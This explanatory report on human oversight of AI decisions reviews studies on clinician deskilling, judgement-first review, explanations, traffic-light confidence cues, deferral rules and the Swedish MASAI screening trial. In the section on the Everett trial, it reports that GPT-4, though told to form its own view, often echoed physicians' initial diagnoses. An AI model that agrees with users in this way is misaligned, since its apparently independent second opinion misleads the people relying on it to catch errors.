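The seven less experienced doctors in Pedersen's study had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before it began. They found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before they had the AI, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% after they stopped. But by the last period, the three doctors with the highest detection rates at the start were doing 71% of the group's colonoscopies, up from 41%. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the improvement between the periods before and after AI use almost disappeared (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). They had expected the doctors to learn something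 lasting from using the AI, but found no sign of this.

The final colonoscopies took place, on average, about 17 months after the first ones, and doctors at this stage might be expected to improve in that time. But the study had no similar doctors who spent those months without AI, so it can't show whether using AI made the seven doctors learn less than they otherwise would have. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

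In *Chest auscultation*, an essay on stethoscopes with built-in AI, Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026) worry that clinicians who defer to the software may never learn to interpret heart and lung sounds. They acknowledge that this skill was declining before such stethoscopes existed, as hospitals turned to X-rays and ultrasound. So if a hospital finds that its younger doctors are poor at some task, AI may not be the cause.

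A trainee's failure to learn could harm human review more than an expert's decline. An expert who has become careless may still sense when an output is wrong, and may recover with practice. A data worker who has only confirmed a model's readings of invoices may not know what a careful reading involves. As experienced staff retire, an organisation could keep the same number of reviewers but gradually lose the ability to check its AI.

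### Learning from an AI

AI can also make people better at judging for themselves. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was going to the right. They gave each estimate before seeing an algorithm's, so they could not have copied its answers. After working with an algorithm that was always correct, they reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. In a follow-up, 50 people worked with the correct algorithm for longer and reduced their error by 3.6 points.

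People also learned mistakes through the same method. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's own estimates by about 2 points. People said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot calculated that both had influenced them equally. Learners can't be relied on to learn only from an AI's correct answers, so someone has to check the answers before using them for teaching.

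The timing of the AI's answer may help explain why the dot estimators learned and the Norwegian doctors apparently did not. The estimators answered before finding out how far off they were. The doctors saw the AI's marks while they were still searching, so they often could not discover what they would have missed. Melbye and colleagues propose that clinicians interpret a chest sound themselves before comparing their interpretation with the software's. This would give them the same kind of feedback the estimators had, but their essay includes no trial of the method. The comparison between estimating dots and performing colonoscopies is also loose, because estimating dots is a far simpler skill and the algorithm used to teach it never made a mistake.

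### Regular practice without AI

The most common proposal for protecting skills is regular work with the AI off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling this in routine work or in simulation. In a letter printed alongside theirs, Levartovsky and Kopylov propose sessions without AI for trainees, along with structured tests of competence. They admit that the training guidelines now being prepared are based on little evidence, and neither letter cites a trial of AI-free work.

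Studies give some reason to doubt that unaided work is enough to protect skill and judgement. After the Polish centres introduced AI, their doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it. If their skill declined, it declined despite far more unaided work than most hospitals would schedule as practice. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, doing 40 unaided cases beforehand did not stop people from following the AI's errors.

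However, neither study tested practice designed to maintain a skill. The Polish doctors did not find out which adenomas they had missed, so working without AI gave them little chance to correct themselves. Vicente and Matute's participants did all their unaided work before they used the AI, when they had no bias to unlearn. Unaided practice might work better if people learned the right answer after each case, as the dot estimators did. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some reviewers to regular practice with feedback and others to their usual work, then compare how well the two groups work without AI.

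If the AI improves detection, a doctor who turns it off to practise on real patients could miss a growth they would otherwise have found. Radiologists can instead practise on old scans with known outcomes, and data workers on old invoices with known totals. Colonoscopy is harder to practise this way, because the doctor has to steer the camera as well as recognise what it shows.

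## What the reviewer sees, and in what order

Practice without AI takes reviewers away from their usual work. An organisation can also try to protect their judgement during each review by choosing what they see and when.

Suppose a radiologist uses software that looks for brain bleeds. In AI-first review, the software's marks are already on the scan when the radiologist opens it. In judgement-first review, the radiologist records a finding, then sees the marks and can change the finding. A second-opinion system also waits for the radiologist's finding, but then responds to it, for example by listing points where its analysis differs. Language models have made second-opinion systems much easier to build.

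### Making people think before they accept advice

Judgement-first review is a form of cognitive forcing, a rule that makes people think before accepting advice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace such rules to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and requirements to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting one.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, provided the early evidence for using cognitive forcing with AI. People in their experiment had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it. These rules reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's answer did. But Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that the rules also made people less likely to follow the AI when it was right. A rule that raises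 both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate is worth having only if the AI is wrong often enough.

People also gave the lowest ratings to the cognitive forcing rules that reduced overreliance the most, according to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024). The rules mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes as a lasting willingness to think hard when nobody requires it. The rules may therefore give the least help to reviewers without that willingness, even though those reviewers are presumably the most likely to confirm an output without thinking.

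### An AI that stopped working

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judgement-first review helps people cope with an AI that works well at first and then malfunctions. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians. They listened to 40 heart sound recordings, half of them normal, and classified each as normal or abnormal.

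The researchers chose the AI's answers themselves but told all participants that it had been 96% accurate in validation tests. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before each recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could listen again and change their own.

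Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten recordings to 58% in the last. The answers people gave before seeing the AI's stayed about as accurate throughout, so the recordings weren't getting harder. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than people did unaided. So in every block they failed to meet one of the two standards for human review.

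In the last block, people who judged first got 52% of the recordings right, compared with 65% for people who saw the AI's answer first. Judging first seems to have made people less accurate, but the evidence is weak. The gap is little more than one recording per person, and it falls just short of statistical significance in a simple test using the published averages and standard deviations. The difference between the groups did change significantly from block to block (p = 0.037), but over the whole experiment they performed about equally. The safer conclusion is that judging first didn't help.

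Participants saw a visual trace of each heart sound as they listened. In the last block, the researchers deliberately paired each sound with the trace of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. People's unaided answers held up, so the mismatch probably did not ruin their ability to classify the sounds. But it may have affected how they responded to the AI, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the AI's wrong answers.

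Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. People who had judged first were no more likely to notice it than the others.

### Why the first answers did not protect the final ones

A reviewer who judges first still has to decide what to do when the AI disagrees. In the last block, every correct first answer conflicted with the AI's answer. To keep their correct answer, participants had to overrule a system they believed was right 96% of the time.

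Deferring to the AI was reasonable given what the researchers had told participants. Suppose a participant classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly and makes errors unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 96% of the time, it is right in eight out of nine disagreements. If its accuracy has dropped to 50%, the participant is right in three out of four disagreements. The best response to a disagreement therefore depends on the AI's current accuracy, and participants had been told only its earlier accuracy.

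Participants did have some evidence that the 96% figure was out of date. A participant would disagree with the AI on about three of the first ten recordings and seven or eight of the last ten. But in the judgement-first group, participants' confidence in their first answers had fallen significantly by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to question themselves instead of the AI as the disagreement grew.

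Agreement can also mislead someone who has judged first. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. A reviewer who has just recorded an answer may take a matching one from the AI as independent confirmation, but in the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI agreed with people only when they were wrong.

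The clinicians in Campagner's data sets also judged before seeing the AI's answer, but they made the opposite mistake and kept their own wrong answers. So committing to an answer first doesn't reliably make people stubborn or deferential. Their beliefs about the AI's accuracy and about their own skill may matter more. The heart-sound participants rated their stethoscope skills at only 3 out of 5 on average.

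Reviewers' first answers can still be useful to the organisation, even if they don't protect the final decision. A hospital that compared these answers with the AI's outputs would have seen disagreements more than double, although hardly any participants noticed that the AI had changed.

### Both orders with a language model

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-first review with a second-opinion system. Seventy US physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with the help of a specially instructed version of GPT-4. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group could read the model's analysis before answering. The 43 in the second-opinion group first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then gave their answers to the model. In both groups, the model could produce a table that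 compared its diagnoses with the physician's and criticised each one.

Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources alone, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points.

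The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect a patient. Similarly, earlier research on decision support found that suggestions made physicians more accurate if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but did little afterwards (cited in Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*).

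These results show how well people use good advice. The model was more accurate than the physicians, so an arrangement that led them to rely on it more would raise their scores, but it could lower them if the model were often wrong. Even with this model, the second opinion worsened physicians' decisions on the diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases and improved them in 36%.

The physicians also influenced the model. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see how often the model's own list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of second-opinion cases, but in only 3% of AI-first cases. The researchers had told the model to ignore the physician's answers when forming its own, but it sometimes failed to. Language models tend to agree with their users, partly because their training rewards answers that people like.

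A model's second opinion that echoes the physician's view is dangerous because it looks like independent support. A hospital could avoid this by having the model analyse the case and store its answer before it receives the physician's. The problem doesn't arise with software that analyses only a scan, since the radiologist's finding can't affect its output.

### Other attempts to make reviewers think

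Forcing also failed in a study of psychiatric emergencies by Vejandla and colleagues (2026). In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 373 people judged the risk of violence with recommendations from a biased AI. None of three forcing methods reduced the AI's influence, and the failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition.

Changing the wording of the advice had worked better in a similar task. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, a 2022 experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI told them what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged something about the case without recommending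 a decision, its bias did not carry over into their decisions. People have to turn a flag into a decision themselves, which may lead them to think about the case even if no rule requires it.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings against chatbots that steer their users, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip and prepare a work presentation. Without warnings, they followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two rates. With only 30 people in each group, the written reply may have helped or hurt somewhat without the trial detecting it, but the results give no reason to add one.

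Ghosh and colleagues had more success with a question about a specific weakness. They gave 214 people office writing tasks in which an AI wrote a plan and then a draft. Before deciding whether to accept the draft, some people had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, others had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work more mentally demanding. Adding the other question didn't help further.

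These differences suggest that making someone pause is less useful than directing them to where an error is likely. A plan to summarise customer reviews may be based on the false assumption that every review is about the same product, and someone who looks for assumptions can find that mistake. The people classifying heart sounds had already listened and formed a judgement, and nothing on the screen helped them tell whether the mistake was theirs or the AI's.

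### Explanations and the cost of checking

An explanation might provide that help, but in earlier experiments explanations had often failed to reduce overreliance, and sometimes made people follow wrong answers more often. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations had been too much work to check. For example, to judge an AI's estimate of the calories in a photographed meal, a person might have to guess the calories in each ingredient and add them up, which takes about as much effort as estimating the total without the AI.

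They tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the drawn route had no clear effect on how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Following a line takes much less effort than finding the way out of a maze that large.

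When the researchers explained the same route with a long list of directions, such as left, up and right, people accepted wrong exits about as often as they did without any explanation. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, people valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the maze was harder.

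Explanations therefore reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task. A small reduction in effort was apparently not enough, since even in the medium mazes, following the drawn route should have been easier than solving the maze.

If checking took less effort, a smaller bonus would also be enough to make it worthwhile for a data worker. An explanation that halved the effort without making the check less effective would reduce the bonus needed in the earlier example from 83 cents per correct record to about 42.

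For an invoice, an explanation that is quick to check could be a box drawn around the number the model read as the total. The worker can see at once whether the model misread a digit and, if the rest of the invoice is visible, whether it used the wrong line. The insurance model's explanation, "not medically necessary", doesn't make checking any quicker, because the reviewer still has to read the patient's file. A link to the passage the model relied on would help more.

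*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* combined explanations with forcing by showing people only part of an explanation and leaving them to work out the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Poonsiriwong and colleagues reported that partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete explanations reduced it more. In these tasks, at least, it was more effective to make answers easier to check than to require more thought.

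None of this helps much with omissions, because software that draws a box around each suspected bleed leaves the bleeds it missed unmarked. The mazes also had an unusual advantage, because every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong explanation. A language model can give a plausible reason for a wrong diagnosis, and *Who Does What?* cites research in which explanations led people to overestimate how accurate such a model was.

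### What radiologists did with a model's reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues tested explanations of this kind on 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or as step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation itself was correct. For the list, "followed" means the radiologist chose the diagnosis at the top.

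| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI | Correct diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (80% counting the whole list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 points higher than the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and significantly higher than the groups that saw the other two formats. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's mistakes.

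The rates at which radiologists followed wrong diagnoses support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses, about the same as those who saw hardly any explanation. They seem to have done better than that group because they followed correct advice more often and because they received it slightly more often, as GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step.

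The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the model was right, but it disappeared when they looked only at cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format. The second comparison left out the cases in which the format most affected the model's answer, so it had less chance of finding a difference.

The list did badly even though listing alternatives is standard medical practice and should discourage people from settling on one diagnosis too early. In three of the seven cases where the top diagnosis was wrong, the correct one appeared further down, but radiologists usually chose the top one anyway. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking of other possibilities. That could explain why radiologists missed diagnoses that were not on the list, but not why they passed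 over correct ones that were on it.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including the group that worked with its best explanation format. Each format was also tested on a different group of only 23 to 30 radiologists, so differences in skill could account for part of the result.

Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, found no effect of format on accuracy when 22 doctors diagnosed lung disease with an AI's help. The doctors saw explanations as tables, flowcharts, decision trees or text with important passages highlighted. They gave the right answer in more than 95% of cases even when the AI was less reliable, so the format had little room to make a difference. But they trusted the highlighted text most and preferred it to the other formats. An organisation that asks its reviewers which explanation they trust could easily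 choose one that makes the AI more persuasive without making the reviewers more accurate.

### Confidence scores and traffic lights

A screen can show how likely the AI is to be right instead of giving reasons. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the AI's success rate, so that about 90% of outputs with a score of 90% are correct. With calibrated scores, a data worker could spend more time on doubtful invoices and less on the rest.

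But people become less careful when the score is reassuring, as the mammogram readers and fact-checkers seem to have done, so reviewers are especially likely to miss mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. An overall accuracy figure is even less informative about the case on the screen, and it can go out of date, as it did in the heart-sound experiment.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues combined both kinds of information. They gave six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 to 72 physicians trained in using AI, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard benchmark. For each case, these physicians saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average of ratings that three language models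 from different families gave the recommendation.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or substantial. The same physicians saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light, so the trial can't show which cue helped. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because only it indicated which three recommendations to doubt.

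The light could do harm if it is green when the recommendation is wrong. Let d be the share of wrong recommendations that get a warning light. If physicians catch a share w of the errors that have a warning and a share g of those with a green light, their overall catch rate is:

c = d·w + (1 − d)·g

Suppose physicians catch 40% of errors without a traffic light, 70% when they see a warning and 20% when they see green. If the light warns about 90% of the errors, they catch 65%. If it warns about only 30%, they catch 35%, fewer than without the light. With these figures, the light helps only if it warns about more than 40% of the errors.

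The planted errors probably made the light seem more reliable than it would be in ordinary use. ChatGPT hadn't made those errors itself, so there was no particular reason to expect the other models to share them. The other models are more likely to share its natural mistakes, especially if their training data was similar. If their errors overlap as much as those of Steyvers's image-recognition networks, the light will often be green for the mistakes that most need a warning.

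A warning light on a correct recommendation could also lead physicians to change it to a wrong one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment with wearable fact-checkers in which faulty devices turned people away from accurate information. Before relying on a traffic light, a hospital should test it on mistakes its AI has made and count how many get a green light.

### Time, annoyance and choosing a design

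Reviewers take longer when they judge a case before seeing the AI's opinion, but on slow tasks the extra time can be modest. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians spent an average of 631 seconds on a case when the AI gave its opinion first and 688 seconds when it gave a second opinion. The difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. Excluding them raised the second average to 723 seconds, about 15% more than the first.

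On a quick task, the same rule could remove most of the benefit of using AI. A data worker who has to type the total from every invoice before seeing the model's answer is doing the job the company bought the model to do. Explanations also take time. In Spitzer's trial, GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning averaged 189 words per case, three times as many as its plain answers. In Chu's study, doctors were slowest with flowcharts.

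How much the extra effort annoys reviewers depends on the setting. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals to tolerate extra effort when the stakes are high, but says people usually abandon demanding systems in routine decisions. In Everett's study, 98% of physicians in the second-opinion group enjoyed working with the AI, which supports the first half of that view. However, they had volunteered for an hour of research and might feel differently after a thousand cases. *Who Does What?* warns that physicians can develop alert fatigue and stop paying attention to repeated prompts, and that forcing sometimes makes automation bias worse.

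Reviewers' preferences are also a poor guide to what works. People in Ghosh's experiment found the question about changing a step more helpful, but the question about assumptions reduced overreliance more.

The best order depends on which mistakes the AI makes. If the software may miss a bleed, it is sensible for the radiologist to look at the whole scan before seeing any of the software's marks, because the marks can cut the search short. None of the experiments on order tested this directly, and the heart-sound results suggest that a radiologist who finds an unmarked bleed may still defer to the software. It would help to require a second look at the scan, or a colleague's opinion, before the radiologist removes a finding because the software disagrees.

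AI-first review makes more sense when the AI is known to be more accurate than its reviewers and they can check its answers quickly. An invoice worker could see the model's total beside the full invoice, with a box around the number it used. The company could still have workers enter totals for a small random sample without seeing the model's answers, to measure how often their totals differ from the model's. At 20 seconds each, 100 of the day's 5,000 invoices would take about 33 minutes.

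Reviewing an insurance claim requires judgement, and a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment. The reviewer's screen could therefore show that the file contains no specialist's letter, and link to the part of the policy that requires one, without recommending a denial. The reviewer would then have to decide whether the missing letter matters, and could phone the doctor's office to ask for it.

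## Dividing cases between people and machines

An organisation can reduce the number of cases its reviewers must check by deciding in advance which cases the AI settles alone, which go to a person, and which get both. Researchers call this deferral, because the AI defers to a person on some cases. For example, an insurer could let its model settle routine claims, send claims from people with rare diseases to a person, and have a reviewer check the model's recommendation when the sum is large. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of the work, which gives some reason to try this.

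### The deferral rule

Suppose a wrong decision on a claim costs the insurer L, and having a person decide the claim costs r. On this particular claim, the AI is wrong with probability p and the person with probability q. The expected cost is pL if the AI decides and qL + r if the person does. The person is therefore the cheaper choice when:

p > q + r/L

If L is $500, r is $10 and q is 4%, the threshold is 4% + 2% = 6%. A claim that the AI has a 10% chance of getting wrong costs $50 on average if the AI settles it and $30 if a person does. If the AI's chance of error is 3%, its expected cost falls to $15, so the insurer should leave the claim to the AI.

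Suppose the AI is wrong on 2% of 900 routine claims and on 20% of 100 unusual ones. If the AI decides every claim, it makes 38 errors, which cost $19,000. If people decide every claim, they make 40 errors, and the errors and their time together cost $30,000. If people decide only the unusual claims and the AI decides the rest, there are 22 errors and the total cost is $12,000.

The threshold depends on how much a mistake costs. If a mistake costs $50, the insurer should send a claim to a person only when the AI's chance of error is above 24%. If it costs $50,000, the threshold is just above 4%.

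The rule doesn't always send the hardest cases to people. If a claim rests on an illegible letter, the AI may have a 30% chance of error and the person 29%. Human review would cost $10 and reduce the expected loss by only $5, so the rule leaves the claim with the AI. Asking for a legible copy would be better, but the rule doesn't include that option.

The insurer can also have a person review the AI's recommendation. If this takes as long as deciding the claim from scratch, the expected cost is:

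[p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f]L + r

Here c is the catch rate and f is the wrongful override rate. For the claim with a 10% chance of AI error, the expected cost is $48.50 if the reviewer catches half of the wrong recommendations and wrongly overrides 3% of the correct ones, compared with $30 for a person who never sees the AI's answer. If the reviewer catches 80% and wrongly overrides 1%, the expected cost falls to $24.50. Using both is therefore the best choice only if seeing the AI's answer does little harm to the reviewer's judgement.

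### When the AI's probabilities are wrong

The rule needs a value of p for each case, and the AI usually supplies it as a confidence score. If the model reports a 3% chance of error on claims it gets wrong 10% of the time, the insurer will leave them with the AI and pay $50 per claim instead of $30.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a threshold can go out of date. In 2023, the researchers ran Google's mammography software at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They had used data from 2016 to set the score above which the software would recall a woman for more tests. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers changed the threshold after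 about two weeks, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

The software could still tell cancers from normal mammograms about as well as before, so an overall test of its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. If an insurer's model began giving confidence scores that were too low, the insurer would at least notice many more claims in the reviewers' queue. If the scores became too high, the queue would shrink, and managers could easily mistake that for an improvement.

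Even a model with perfectly calibrated scores makes some errors with high confidence. If it settles 10,000 claims that each have a 1% chance of error, about 100 decisions will be wrong and no person will review them. Under the rule, this loss is acceptable because finding the errors would cost more. But the calculation assumes the errors are scattered, and all 100 could be denials of the same drug to people with the same disease.

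A division that works better overall can miss cases that the old arrangement caught. British screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with AI software, the new pair found 231 cancers that two people had missed, but missed 40 that two people had found.

### Queues made up of difficult cases

An organisation will probably measure its reviewers' error rate on an ordinary mix of cases, but the cases they receive through deferral are the ones that are difficult for the AI. If the insurer's staff are wrong on 4% of all claims but 15% of the difficult ones, the right threshold for those claims is 17%. With a threshold of 6%, the insurer would pay staff to decide some claims less accurately than the AI would.

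The choice of cases sent to people can also change how well they judge. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that deferral methods tend to send people too many of whichever kind of case was rare in the AI's training data. When they made one type of galaxy scarce in the training data, about 90% of the images that two of the three methods sent to people were of that type.

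Researchers asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred images into smooth and non-smooth galaxies. One group saw equal numbers of each type, and for two other groups, 90% of the images were of one type. People were less accurate on the more common type. They correctly classified 72% of smooth galaxies when the two types were equally common, but 62% when most of the images were smooth.

This is the opposite of the prevalence effect, in which people miss the rare type. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix and grew suspicious of giving the same answer repeatedly. In the lopsided queues, the longer people had repeated one answer, the more often they were wrong when they switched. They were never told whether they were right, whereas Epping's labellers learned from feedback how common blasts were. That may explain why the two groups made opposite mistakes.

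The experiment varied the mix of types, not their difficulty, so it doesn't show how an unbroken run of hard cases affects people. Pesenti and colleagues cite some encouraging evidence on this from a 2023 study by Hemmer and colleagues, in which people who worked on deferred cases were more satisfied with the task and more confident in their ability than people given a random selection.

### Systems that learn when to defer

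Engineers can train a system to decide when to defer, rather than set a threshold by hand. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1957 work on classifiers that could decline to answer. Madras and colleagues (2018) took account of the strengths and biases of the person who would get the case next. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) then showed how to train the classifier and the deferral rule together, with a mathematical guarantee that the training aims at the right target.

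In their method, the training data contain each case, its correct answer and the answer a person gave. The system treats "defer" as one more possible answer, alongside "pay" and "deny". For each case, training tries to minimise:

−ln P(correct answer) − m · ln P(defer)

Here P is the probability the system assigns to an answer, and m is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The first term rewards the system for giving the correct answer. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on cases that the person got right. Ideally, the system learns to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as its own best answer. This is the deferral rule with a review cost of zero. The organisation can limit the cost by capping the share of cases that go to people, for example at 10%.

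The basic method assumes the person is always equally reliable. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person who improves with practice and then tires, so each case the system sends affects how well the person handles later ones. Mou's system instead uses a running record of whether the person has recently been right. Other current work, listed in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), covers teams of experts and experts the system did not encounter in training.

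Mou's system outperformed standard learned deferral on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts were simulated. In a hospital, the system would get feedback on the radiologist's accuracy only from the cases it deferred, and only after someone had established the correct diagnosis, which could take two years for a mammogram with a missed tumour.

### The Swedish mammography trial

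The best field evidence on dividing cases comes from breast screening. In an earlier study reported by Health Imaging, Christian Leibig, of the Berlin company Vara, and colleagues tested software that cleared mammograms it classified as normal with high confidence and referred the rest to a radiologist. The software could have cleared 63% of one set of past mammograms, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*. Together, the software and a radiologist would have detected 89.8% of cancers, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist alone, with slightly fewer false alarms. But the radiologists had read those mammograms without the software, so the study couldn't show how using it might change their behaviour.

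The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more cautious division on patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, reports the trial's main results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, or to screening in which the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

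The score ran from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported interim results for about the first 40,000 women in the AI group in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The last column of the table shows how steeply the number of cancers rose with the score.

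| AI risk score | Radiologists | Women screened | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

In the full trial, screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). The remaining cancers were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The result was enough to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which was the researchers' goal. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without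 cancer in both groups.

Radiologists also did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted 61,248 readings in that group and 109,692 in the standard group. Only 7.2% of mammograms in the AI group scored 10 and needed a second reader.

### The radiologists' part in the result

In this trial, the AI determined how much human attention each mammogram received but never cleared one by itself, so the results don't show that a screening programme can safely leave low-risk mammograms unread by people.

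Based on the interim results, radiologists reading at Lång's assumed rate of 50 mammograms an hour would have spent about 610 hours on those that scored 1 to 7, or roughly 100 hours for each of the six cancers they found. At $5 each, these readings are worthwhile only if finding a cancer is worth more than about $25,000, even before counting the harm of needless recalls. The radiologists also had information the software lacked. About a quarter of recalls among women whose mammograms had a single reader followed symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump.

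Radiologists often overruled the software. It flagged about 1% of mammograms as extra high risk, and the researchers told the radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9%. In the interim results, 136 of the 189 flagged women they recalled had cancer. These figures don't show how many of the women they did not recall also had cancer.

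The trial also can't show whether seeing the AI's output made each radiologist's judgement better or worse. Radiologists in the AI group could see the risk score from the start, turned on the marks after an initial reading, and usually had no second reader. The trial tested these changes together. No one measured how the same radiologists would have judged the same mammograms without the AI, so their catch rate and wrongful override rate are unknown.

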